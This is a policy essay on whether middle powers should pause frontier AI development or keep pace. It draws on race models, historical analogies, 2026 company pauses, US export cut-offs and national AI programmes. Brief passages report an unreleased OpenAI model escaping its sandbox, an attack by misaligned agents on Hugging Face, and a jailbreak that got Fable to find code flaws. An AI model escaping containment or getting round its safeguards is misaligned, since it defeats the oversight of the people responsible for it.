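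In the simplest case the risk is a constant λ per year for as long as the frontier is ahead of safety. Let *x* be the rate at which both firms' profits grow if both race. If both advance only as fast as safety does, profits grow at *gx*. Two equal firms therefore do better by pacing themselves forever than by racing forever if

λ > (1 − *g*)*x*

If racing makes profits grow by 20 percent a year and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm, the firms are better off pacing once the risk of disaster passes 10 percent a year.

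Even then, each firm might gain by pulling ahead of the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that the two firms race when the risk is low, and that only pacing is stable when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both are stable, as in the trust game. Faster progress on safety widens the range in which pacing is stable, but never enough to rule out racing altogether.

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races, while the leader moves a certain distance ahead of safety and then waits until either safety or the rival catches up. The leader's pause doesn't make the follower speed up, because the follower was already going as fast as it could, so *r* is zero. The follower's progress also adds no danger until it draws level, because the risk depends only on the more capable firm. Once they are level, the two may hold back together.

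This result is much better than the one in Roussel and colleagues' Subversion world, where a leader pauses and a laggard overtakes it. One reason is that the states in that model choose only once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's leader can resume at will before the other firm overtakes it, so it gives up much less than it would with a permanent pause.

But pacing depends on the leader being able to see the follower's progress. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where each firm can hide its latest systems for a time. A firm that breaks the arrangement can then build a larger lead before the other responds, which makes cheating more attractive and pacing harder to sustain. They think their results might apply to the United States and China as well as to firms. In either case, their assumption that a fast follower's systems do no harm is hard to accept.

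### Biological weapons and the Swedish bomb

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best historical example for those who think that restraint by one party makes others move faster. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Soviet government signed the 1972 convention banning these weapons, then secretly expanded its own work. It set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, as cover, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

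The Soviet Union did not slow down with the United States. It is harder to say whether it sped up because the United States had stopped. Soviet work on biological weapons went back to the 1920s, and scientists did much to bring about the expansion by telling the leadership that their country was falling behind in molecular biology. Many Soviet officials also thought that the American programme had continued in secret. Ken Alibek, deputy head of Biopreparat, said he believed this until he visited the American sites in December 1991.

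American restraint did not slow officials who thought this way, because they believed the race was still going on. The 1972 convention has no inspectors. Inspections might have persuaded some of these officials otherwise, but they might also have changed nothing, since a government that expects to be the only one with a weapon still has reasons to want it.

Nixon's advisers thought that biological weapons had little military use for a country with nuclear ones, so the United States had given up little that it needed. The people most at risk from the Soviet program's expansion were probably those who lived near its plants.

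Sweden's position was more like that of a middle power today. Its military began studying nuclear weapons in 1945 and by the late 1950s wanted about 100 small ones to deter a Soviet invasion. The government kept putting off the decision, dropped the idea in the 1960s and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. According to later Western estimates, the Soviet stockpile grew from about 1,600 warheads in 1960 to more than 11,000 in 1970, but the timing alone doesn't show that Swedish restraint encouraged Moscow.

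Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons almost certainly did not speed up the arms race, and it could not have slowed it either. The Soviet Union was competing with the United States, and 100 Swedish weapons would have amounted to less than 1 percent of the Soviet stockpile in 1970. Sweden also had some protection, because it cooperated secretly with NATO members and its leaders had some reason to expect American help in a war. Restraint might have been much riskier for a country without such support.

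### The company pauses of 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They did not ask for a pause. They argued that no single company or country can slow things down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position in the same way.

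Within three weeks OpenAI had slowed down alone. It paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where the company runs such systems, Heath (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after further security failures. It later said this had seriously hurt its competitive position. It also dropped plans to release the successor to its leading model, GPT-6 Astra. As of 1 December, it was unclear whether the September pause had ended, according to Webtekno's Turkish report *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*.

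Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. It had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and would now wait 14 days before using a new model to help build better ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company denied that any safety incident had caused the delay and said it had used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues.

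Rivals kept releasing models throughout. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, after OpenAI's August pause and before Anthropic's own. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to the news aggregator Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The companies that had paused also kept selling. Anthropic released two more models on 9 November, and *AI #196*, by the blogger thezvi, noted new OpenAI models later that month.

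None of this shows that anyone sped up in response to a pause. Work on a model released in October began many months earlier, and there is no public evidence that Google brought a date forward because OpenAI had stopped. For the companies' schedules, the most likely value of *r* over these few months is about zero. The pauses were also too short and too recent to show how a rival would respond to a year-long pause.

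The companies' statements suggest they are willing to slow down together. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff in September that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). When Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies have since given evaluators less access than they promised. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed pacing but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

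Even if several companies really did slow down, that would not prove they were following each other, because the same incidents had alarmed them all and the US government had delayed some releases. Fortune (2026) reported in July that officials had made OpenAI delay the full launch of GPT-5.6, and that export controls had made two Anthropic models unavailable for several weeks.

Rivals also have trouble seeing a pause. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The article accepts that some delay happened, because Anthropic also reported one in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. A rival that can't see a pause has no reason to speed up in response, but it can't match the pause either.

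Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a partial remedy on 22 November. He wants developers to agree on a common ceiling for the capability of their models until they can monitor the models better. He suggests perplexity as one measure of capability. It shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives OpenAI's own results, on a logarithmic scale, as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. However, each laboratory tests on different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing its score. If a company promised to stay under such a ceiling, its rivals would still have to rely heavily on trust.

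### Slowing down without losing the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued that AI companies should slow down, but not so much that China overtakes them. He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face in July had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He proposed that companies first admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments finally seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

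Amodei proposes that American companies slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects. If they slow down by more, he argues, those projects could move ahead and threaten national security. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that he also wants tighter chip controls and stronger protection against model theft, measures he thinks could widen the lead over the next three to five years.

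The present lead is probably too short for what Amodei wants to do with it. He writes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but he puts the lead of American companies at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, his colleague Chhabra estimates the lead at 6 to 9 months and thinks it would be closer to 18 if Chinese developers could not copy American models. Gaining the full year or two therefore requires either a longer lead or Chinese cooperation.

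American developers may have more room to slow down than these figures suggest. A slower American frontier would give Chinese developers less to copy, so they would slow somewhat too, whether they wanted to or not. thezvi also argues that China might catch up with the frontier but be unable to push it much further. He doesn't regard the Chinese threat as a strong objection to a pause.

According to Kumari, President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down, saying that the United States was ahead of China and had to stay there because "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's leaders also dismissed Amodei's proposal, calling it a "Cold War playbook". Trump's remark implies that winning alone is the best outcome, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Amodei also wants the United States to stay ahead, but he thinks it can use part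 of its lead to work on safety. Both men worry about a rival that keeps going while America slows down, and neither argument requires China to speed up in response.

The fourth premise depends on the claim that being overtaken is harmful, which needs its own defence. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, when factories, energy and alliances matter too.

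In November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also claims that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety policy, those companies almost always become more interested in that policy. If he is right, *r* is negative for safety practices that help a company recruit. He offers no similar evidence about slower training, which gives a competitor an obvious advantage.

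### When the party that pauses is small

Amodei's concern about how much of his company's lead to give up doesn't apply to a middle power, which has no lead. Its own pause would barely reduce frontier development. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pause by a firm far behind has no effect on the risk.

Rivals would also gain little from a middle power's restraint. Under Pham and colleagues' payoff rule for races with several players, if everyone is playing Unsafe and one company switches to Safe, each of the others earns an extra 0.4 points per round in a race of two, but only about 0.06 in a race of five. Those companies are equals, whereas a middle power's laboratories are much smaller than OpenAI or Google, so rivals would probably gain even less from their restraint.

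Even an implausibly strong reaction from rivals would add little to the world's frontier research. Suppose a country does 1 percent of that research and stops, and its rivals add two units of effort for every unit it gave up. The world's total would rise by 1 percent, which is less than frontier AI companies might add in an ordinary month. The same arithmetic weakens the case for pausing to set an example. If rivals cut one unit for every unit the country gave up, the total would fall by only 2 percent.

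A more realistic worry is that the work would move abroad. Researchers in Paris or Toronto who could no longer work on large models at home would easily find jobs in California, and their investors could follow them. The world would then have about as much frontier AI as before, but the country that paused would have lost some of its best people and have no authority over the companies they joined.

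The argument against restraint is stronger in areas where a middle power has a large role. If South Korea held back its high-bandwidth memory, both leaders would very probably respond by spending heavily on their own factories. If a state stopped developing military AI, a neighbour of similar strength might see an opportunity. But a middle power's pause on general-purpose models is unlikely to make anyone else go faster, and most of the harm would fall on the country that paused.

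## What falling behind would cost

How much a country would lose by pausing depends on what it could still get from others. People who say that no state can risk falling behind assume that the best AI systems are much better than the alternatives, that their owners can refuse to sell them, and that a country without them would suffer serious harm that it could not easily undo. If the best systems were only slightly better, a refusal to sell them would do little damage. If they were always on sale, a country could import them as it imports aircraft.

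An Oxford report, *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), describes a trade-off between dependence and weakness for states without frontier AI. If such a state adopts American or Chinese systems, the supplier can take its data, hold back the best capabilities or impose bad terms of trade. Limiting its use of foreign systems reduces this dependence, but other countries then pull ahead in productivity, science and military power.

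### The June 2026 cut-off

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. The company gave access only to selected partners, who could then repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. A month later, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment noted in *Cut Off* that these partners were all American companies. Around the start of June, Anthropic extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, according to Winter-Levy.

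The foreign partners had access for less than two weeks. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, a more limited version for the public, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

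The order was an export control directive. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). American export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, which would explain why the order applied even inside Anthropic's offices. In AI, Washington had previously used such controls mainly on chips and the machines that make them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the order an escalation and tells AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

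The letter gave no detailed reasons. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that mainly involved asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

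Officials also limited OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 that month, though it is less clear what legal power they used, if any. Winter-Levy writes in one place that the government seemed to put pressure on OpenAI, and in another that it barred a public release.

The government lifted the restrictions on Anthropic in two steps. In a letter of 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again (Geo News, *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models*, 2026). About 100 American organisations regained access. On 30 June the department lifted its controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). The company had added a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block attempts to exploit software flaws (Kanchwala,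 *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, 2026). The government later lifted its restrictions on OpenAI too.

The episode shows that the United States can withdraw access to the best models with a letter. Being an ally gave no protection. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, yet the order, as Anthropic describes it, made no exception for the institute's foreign staff. When access began to return, American organisations got it first. Lutnick reportedly lifted the controls because Anthropic had agreed to detect and fix security risks, so there is little sign that foreign governments influenced the decision.

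The episode is much weaker evidence that Washington would use access to extract concessions. Washington gave national security as its reason and restored access in less than three weeks. We also can't learn much from the episode about a world in which Americans have the best AI and others do not, because Americans lost these models too. Selected American organisations had Mythos 5 while foreign ones did not for only about five days at the end of June.

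### Whether access will become scarcer

Leicht had predicted such restrictions in May, for three reasons. First, developers and officials will want to keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals, and developers will want to stop rivals from copying their models by training on the outputs. Second, computing power is scarce. A software company can sell another licence at almost no cost, but an AI company needs chips and electricity for every answer its model gives, so foreign customers have less bargaining power than they had with Microsoft. Third, once the US government controls access for security reasons, it may use that control in unrelated disputes.

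Leicht expects a queue more than a permanent ban. American security agencies would get a new model first, then trusted defenders (mostly American companies), then customers who pass strict checks. Everyone else would get it some months later, often with limits on how much they could use it. If he is right, many countries would wait several months for each new model, and would still be waiting for one when the next came out.

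Middle powers would probably wait longer for the best American systems if Washington came to see AI mainly as a weapon. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that a state that expects AI to bring military victory has reason to guard its best systems from third countries as well as from its rival.

Private companies have also denied foreign states technology at critical moments. In *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, Gupta (2026) recalls that Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection on the way to attack Russian ships in 2022 because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his Starlink satellite service in the area. In 2026, the American company Planet Labs withheld satellite images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone at the White House's request.

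But cutting off customers also hurts the United States. Heather West told Kliment that some people already worry about new American export controls, and that this is an argument for running Chinese open-weight models on their own machines. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes American leadership at the frontier as a narrow and probably shrinking opportunity to shape how AI spreads. Each cut-off reduces that opportunity, so Washington has a reason to keep restrictions short, at least while customers have good alternatives.

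### How far behind the alternatives are

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that China's best models, most of them open, score about as well on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. West puts the Chinese lag at four to eight months. These estimates measure slightly different gaps, since some Chinese models are closed and some open-weight models come from other countries, but all are well under a year.

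Estimates of how far open-weight models lag are probably too low for the most sensitive capabilities if they start from the date of public release. Anthropic's first partners were using Mythos while everyone else had only weaker models, so the relevant gap was between open-weight models and a system most people could not buy.

The lag would also be longer if followers had less to copy. A middle power that was cut off would lose the American model at once, and the Chinese substitute might then improve more slowly. ChinaTalk estimates that China would lag by 13 to 14 months if it could not learn from American work. This is a rough upper limit, since no ban could stop every idea from spreading.

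How much less useful a lagging model is depends on the pace of progress as well as the length of the lag. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, a model four months behind the best one can handle tasks half as long. If the doubling takes a year, the same lag leaves it able to handle tasks 79 percent as long. With a four-month doubling and a lag of 13 or 14 months, it can handle tasks about a tenth as long.

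Many users would hardly notice even a large gap. ORF Middle East (2026) considers Chinese open-weight models good enough for most business work and far cheaper than American ones. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that models close to the best can bring most of the benefits in manufacturing, health care and shipping if organisations build them into their work. It makes an exception for certain military uses, where a slightly faster model might decide the outcome.

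Leicht disagrees, because he thinks companies need AI at least as good as their competitors have, and defenders need AI at least as good as their attackers have. Both views are probably right, but about different jobs. A hospital that uses AI to write up patients' notes needs an accurate model, and loses nothing if a hospital in Boston has a better one. A bank that uses AI to look for weaknesses in its own software is competing with thieves, so having the best model may matter a great deal.

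The economist Cristina Caffarra rejects the premise that frontier models are at the core of all value. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), she attacks Leicht's proposals and the Europe 2031 scenario, which she sums up as predicting that Europe will be finished in five years without frontier models. By her account, Leicht now agrees that Europe has the data and industrial skills to apply AI in its factories. They disagree about whether Europe needs close ties with American laboratories to do it. Governments would learn more from a trial in which similar factories used American and open-weight models for the same work than from another general ranking of models.

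Open-weight models also offer some protection against a cut-off, because nobody can withdraw a file that a country has already downloaded. Chatham House considers them much better for middle powers than foreign proprietary models, but still a form of dependence. Their developers can stop publishing new versions, and a country needs enough chips to run them.

### The Carnegie Endowment's four scenarios

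Winter-Levy combines the frontier premium with the speed of progress to describe four possible worlds. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast, the premium is large, and one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy. Computing power brings large gains, developers learn to prevent copying, and American export controls keep China short of chips. The United States then has the ability and a reason to restrict access to the best systems.

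The other three worlds are Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. Their positions in the table are inferred from their names, and their losses are inferred from the two variables.

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | *Adopt for Advantage.* A laggard grows more slowly than countries that use AI well, but can still buy the same tools later. | *Tiered Access.* A laggard gets weaker systems than favoured countries do, but has time to negotiate or find substitutes. |
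| **Fast progress** | *Transform or Die.* A laggard can get good AI, but loses whole industries to countries that reorganise around it sooner. | *Chokepoint World.* A laggard loses access to the best systems and falls further behind with each new one. |

The argument that a state must not fall behind in building models is strongest in Chokepoint World. In the two worlds with a small premium, a country falls behind by failing to use AI. Transform or Die could still be very harsh, because a country could lose its car industry even if no one denied it anything.

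In late 2026 progress was fast and open-weight models were still only months behind, which was closer to Transform or Die than to Chokepoint World. But Winter-Levy warns that the speed of progress and the leader's advantage are linked, since heavy spending on computing power can increase both. The world may also move from one scenario to another, and the June cut-off was an early sign of how Chokepoint World might work.

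### Security

The clearest danger to a country that falls behind is a cyberattack by AI that its defenders cannot match. 80,000 Hours expects a Chinese model as good as Mythos within months of the original. If its developer publishes it, criminals will be able to use it too. If that happens six months after selected defenders first get Mythos, those defenders will have had six months to find and repair flaws in their systems, while defenders elsewhere will start on the same day as the attackers. A lag of only six months can therefore put a country in danger.

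Some of the protection reaches countries without access. When an American company fixes a flaw in a widely used browser or operating system, users in Japan and Brazil get the update too. A country without access is most exposed in software that only it uses, such as the systems that run its tax office or power grid.

Allies' interests may also conflict. Leicht suggests that American intelligence agencies might want to see which flaws a new model finds and exploit some before they are fixed. Even friendly countries could then receive fixes late.

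The June cut-off was too short to show how much damage a lack of access would do. Anthropic said that other models could find the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed, but the flaws were minor and the model was Fable, so this is weak evidence about the full abilities of Mythos. Still, the case for having the best system soonest is strongest in security, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed.

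### Income and taxes

The economic worry is that income now paid to local workers will go to foreign AI companies that the government cannot easily tax. Suppose a European firm spends €100 to have a worker do a task, and the state collects €40 of that in income tax and social contributions. If the firm instead pays a Californian company €30 for AI that does the same task, its profit rises by €70, and the state collects €17.50 from a 25 percent tax on profits. The state loses €22.50 in revenue, and €30 leaves the country.

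The loss could be much smaller if the worker finds another job, since the country then has the worker's new output as well as the firm's higher profit. It would be larger if the AI cost €90, because the firm would gain only €10, the state would collect €2.50 of that, and €90 would go abroad. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on the price of AI, which depends partly on the frontier premium. If a free open-weight model can do nearly the same work, an American company cannot charge much more than the cost of running that model. A firm that runs the open model in a local data centre also keeps more of the money in the country.

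*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an extreme scenario in which AI makes the United States so dominant that it produces, for example, 99 percent of the world's GDP. This could happen only if AI transformed industry very quickly and most of the gains stayed in one country.

There is also good reason to expect the gains to spread, because AI needs things like factories, workers and customers to be useful, and most of these are outside the United States. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* argues that other countries can therefore expect a significant share of the economic gains if they keep access to frontier AI. On this view, the most serious economic danger is losing access, and a country can benefit by buying AI without owning the company that makes it.

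Governments may struggle to tax foreign AI companies even when they have the legal power. In June 2025 Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. If AI companies earned much more than today's digital services do, governments would have more reason to tax them, but Washington would probably defend them at least as hard.

### Bargaining power

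The Canadian case also shows that the United States had considerable influence over its allies before any of them depended on American AI. That dependence would give it another source of leverage. ECFR cites American demands for trade and regulatory concessions from Britain as an example of a country using its technological dominance. Leicht expects the Trump administration to treat AI access like other forms of leverage, which it often combines, for instance by holding up a technology deal over a dispute about food standards.

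In an interview that Reed summarises, Leicht says that a dominant state might want a weaker country's land, a military base or a natural resource, and that a country without economic leverage could do little to refuse. This forecast is for a world in which frontier AI has become essential to the economy, and it is less persuasive for a country that can switch to an open-weight model within a few weeks.

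Some governments may decide that dependence is worth it. Chatham House notes that siding with one superpower brings advanced technology quickly, without the cost of developing it, and can be the most rational choice for a state facing acute security threats. But the junior partner may have to accept the superpower's standards and values, and has few options if the superpower's priorities change.

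Lost bargaining power also matters to a government that wants the AI race to slow down, because such a government has most to gain from influencing the leading country. If it fears losing access to American models, it may hesitate to press Washington for restraint or to join an agreement that Washington opposes.

A state can have bargaining power without a frontier model. South Korea's memory chips give it influence in Washington that a mediocre AI model of its own would not. Falling behind in models therefore hurts a country most when it has nothing else the leading countries need.

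### Whether a laggard can catch up

Latecomers to earlier technologies could often copy the leaders' methods and skip some of their mistakes. *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026) argues that late adopters may not catch up so easily this time. If AI helps its owners build better AI, the leaders may keep pulling ahead, and may also refuse to share what they have.

The record so far is more encouraging, at least for latecomers with skilled researchers and chips. At the end of 2024 the most advanced AI companies were all American. A month later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled theirs, and Chinese developers have stayed close behind since. Most middle powers have much less computing power than China, so they could not easily repeat this, but they can use the open-weight models that Chinese developers have released.

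The Carnegie paper warns that countries that wait for certainty may be too late, and cites Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s and China's in electric vehicles in the 2010s as bets that paid off. Taiwan came late to chips and China came late to cars, but both succeeded by entering a new part of the industry early. Their success is a reason to act soon, but not to copy what the current leaders are doing.

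A country that mainly uses AI can even save money by waiting. Leicht expects that Mythos's abilities might be very cheap a year later, although the newest model would still be expensive. A government that adopts AI two years late can therefore get a better system for less than early adopters paid. But it cannot take back secrets that hackers have already stolen, and it may find it very hard to rebuild industries that closed in the meantime.

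## Ways of keeping pace and what each requires

A government that wants to keep pace can build a frontier model alone or with other countries, secure access to models that others build, or concentrate on using AI well. The costs vary widely. South Korea started its national programme with about $136 million, but Leicht thinks a project that could compete with the American laboratories would cost about $500 billion.

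### A national frontier model

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) bases the case for owning a frontier model on two premises. One is that the best systems will give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage. The other is that no ally can rely on the United States to share them, because a volatile administration controls access and Congress does not restrain it. A country that accepts both premises should build its own model at almost any cost, since it would otherwise be at the mercy of whoever had one.

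Leicht wrote the essay within days of the June cut-off. He accepts the logic but doubts the premises. Fast followers may be good enough, the United States may be more reliable than it looked that week, or a new technique may replace today's. He still thinks the evidence is moving towards the worst case. However, open-weight models are only a short way behind the leading ones, which is evidence that fast followers will be good enough, at least outside security.

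Even if both premises are true, a single country may be unable to act on them, and Leicht thinks none could. Private investors outside the United States do not have enough capital for such a project, so governments would have to pay, and none could do so alone. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Chatham House reports that Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan brought promises of more than £14 billion in new foreign investment, less than 3 percent of that sum.

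South Korea has tried to get close to the frontier for much less money. In June 2025 its government launched a competition to build Korean models that perform about 95 percent as well as the world's best, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*. Five groups of companies took part, and the government committed about 200 billion won ($136 million) to support them, The Korea Times (2025) reported. Each round eliminates some of the groups.

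The firm Artificial Analysis combines several tests of AI models into a single Intelligence Index. A Korean news report, 이, in *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*, compares the best Korean model with the world's leader on that index:

| | World leader | Best Korean model | Gap | Korean score as a share of the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **January 2026** | GPT-5.2, 51 | 32 | 19 | 63% |
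| **August 2026** | Claude Opus 5, 63 | Motif 3, 47 | 16 | 75% |

In August, all four teams still in the competition scored at least 31 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of the main European and Canadian models. That is a very good result for a programme of this size, but well short of the target of 95 percent of the leader's score, which would have been about 60. Artificial Analysis has since revised the index, so later scores are not comparable with these.

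The government then eliminated Motif, the startup with the best score. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that Motif lost its place despite strong results on international tests. Benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points in the government's evaluation, and experts and users gave the rest. Of the remaining developers, Upstage had the highest score, 42, according to Edaily. (SemiAnalysis puts Upstage 10 points behind Motif rather than 5, perhaps because it compares a different Upstage model.) Eliminating Motif widened the gap to the leader from 16 points to 21, though a government may have good reasons to prefer a company that can turn its model into a working service.

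Officials have concluded that the programme was too small. Ryu Je-myung, a vice minister of science, said that the gap had widened since Anthropic announced Mythos in April. It appears to have narrowed on the index, though a general index may barely measure the skill at finding software flaws that made Mythos unusual. The ministry now plans a separate frontier programme worth 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), of which 3.85 trillion is for chips. It is due to start in March 2027, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). Critics ask how it differs from the existing competition, which already had nearly the same aim.

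The new budget is more than twenty times the old one, but still less than 3 percent of what Leicht's project would spend in an average year. The gap in hardware is larger. The government promised the surviving teams about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for the second half of 2026. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht guessed that a competitive project would need 3 million chips of that generation.

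Leicht also doubts that a country can settle for being a fast follower. A follower that does all its own research spends nearly as much as the leader and never has the best product to sell. One that copies the leader spends less, but the leader can hide its methods or stop selling its models. South Korea's results suggest that Leicht overstates how much a follower must spend, since Motif reached three-quarters of the leader's score for a tiny fraction of the money. They don't show that a follower could keep up if leaders withheld their methods or models, because Korean developers probably learned a lot from work that others had published. A national programme like South Korea's is likely to fail if the leaders learn to keep their methods secret.

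A country that builds a successful AI company can still lose it to a foreign buyer. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, which many people in Britain took as a compliment to the country's researchers. Chatham House now calls the sale a major strategic loss and wants governments to have the power to block such sales.

### A pooled project

Sharing the work makes economic sense because most of the cost of a model comes before anyone uses it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI site, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. If a model cost $5 billion to train, ten countries could each pay $500 million and then run as many copies as they needed in their own data centres.

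The article, which draws on the Oxford blueprint, argues that middle powers already have much of what they need. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips, and the EU plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 each by 2027. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* concludes that pooled computing power would probably be enough to produce frontier models within a few years, but that keeping up afterwards would probably take much more investment.

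That qualification explains most of the gap between this estimate and Leicht's. Training one leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and may soon cost several billion. Leicht's $500 billion would cover four years of a laboratory that has to keep up with the frontier, including its own data centres and salaries high enough to attract researchers from American companies. The five gigafactories together would have about a sixth of the chips he thinks necessary, and the laboratory would have to share them with other users. A coalition that budgeted for one model could produce a good one and fall behind again within a year.

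ECFR hopes to avoid some of this expense by backing different methods, such as AI that learns to act in the physical world. It cites experts who think the current approach may soon reach its limits, and it wants programmes like the Franco-German initiative, which 30 leading researchers support, to work together. Leicht, by contrast, thinks that only one way of building a frontier model is known to work and that the coalition should copy it exactly, because basic research would produce results too late. ECFR's approach is cheaper, but it depends on the American laboratories stalling, and they showed little sign of that in 2026.

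Supporters of pooling often cite Airbus and CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's members pay roughly in proportion to their national income, and its physicists publish their results, so nobody has to decide which government may use a discovery first. But if countries jointly built a model that could break into computer systems, they would have to agree on who keeps a copy of its parameters, whose armed forces may use it and who can block its release.

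Airbus is a closer comparison because its product competes with an American company's. Britain's government pulled out in 1969, before the first aircraft flew, and British Aerospace did not join until ten years later. Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, more than thirty years after its founding. It could take that long because airlines buy the same design for decades, whereas an AI model may be the best in the world for only a few months.

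Governments that pay for a project usually want its jobs and buildings too. The OECD article suggests a few core sites, along with federated learning, in which each computing centre trains on its own data and shares what the model has learned but not the data. A French agency and the University of Bristol are working on this. It might reassure governments that do not want sensitive data to leave the country, but it is far from clear whether it would be fast enough for a frontier model.

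Leicht's plan would give governments very little control. They would fund a company that worked like an American laboratory, and each country would appoint one person to deal with it. This might let the company move faster, but ministers would struggle to explain to voters why they had spent so much on a "sovereign" project they could not direct.

Leicht's ideal members are the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. He expects Britain, Japan and South Korea to stay out at first, because they still hope to get what they want from Washington directly. The rest could afford the average of $125 billion a year, which is about half a percent of the combined output of the EU, Canada and Australia. But the United States could offer any member data centres or exemptions from export controls in return for leaving, so he wants all of them to hand over their money on the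 first day, with no way to get it back.

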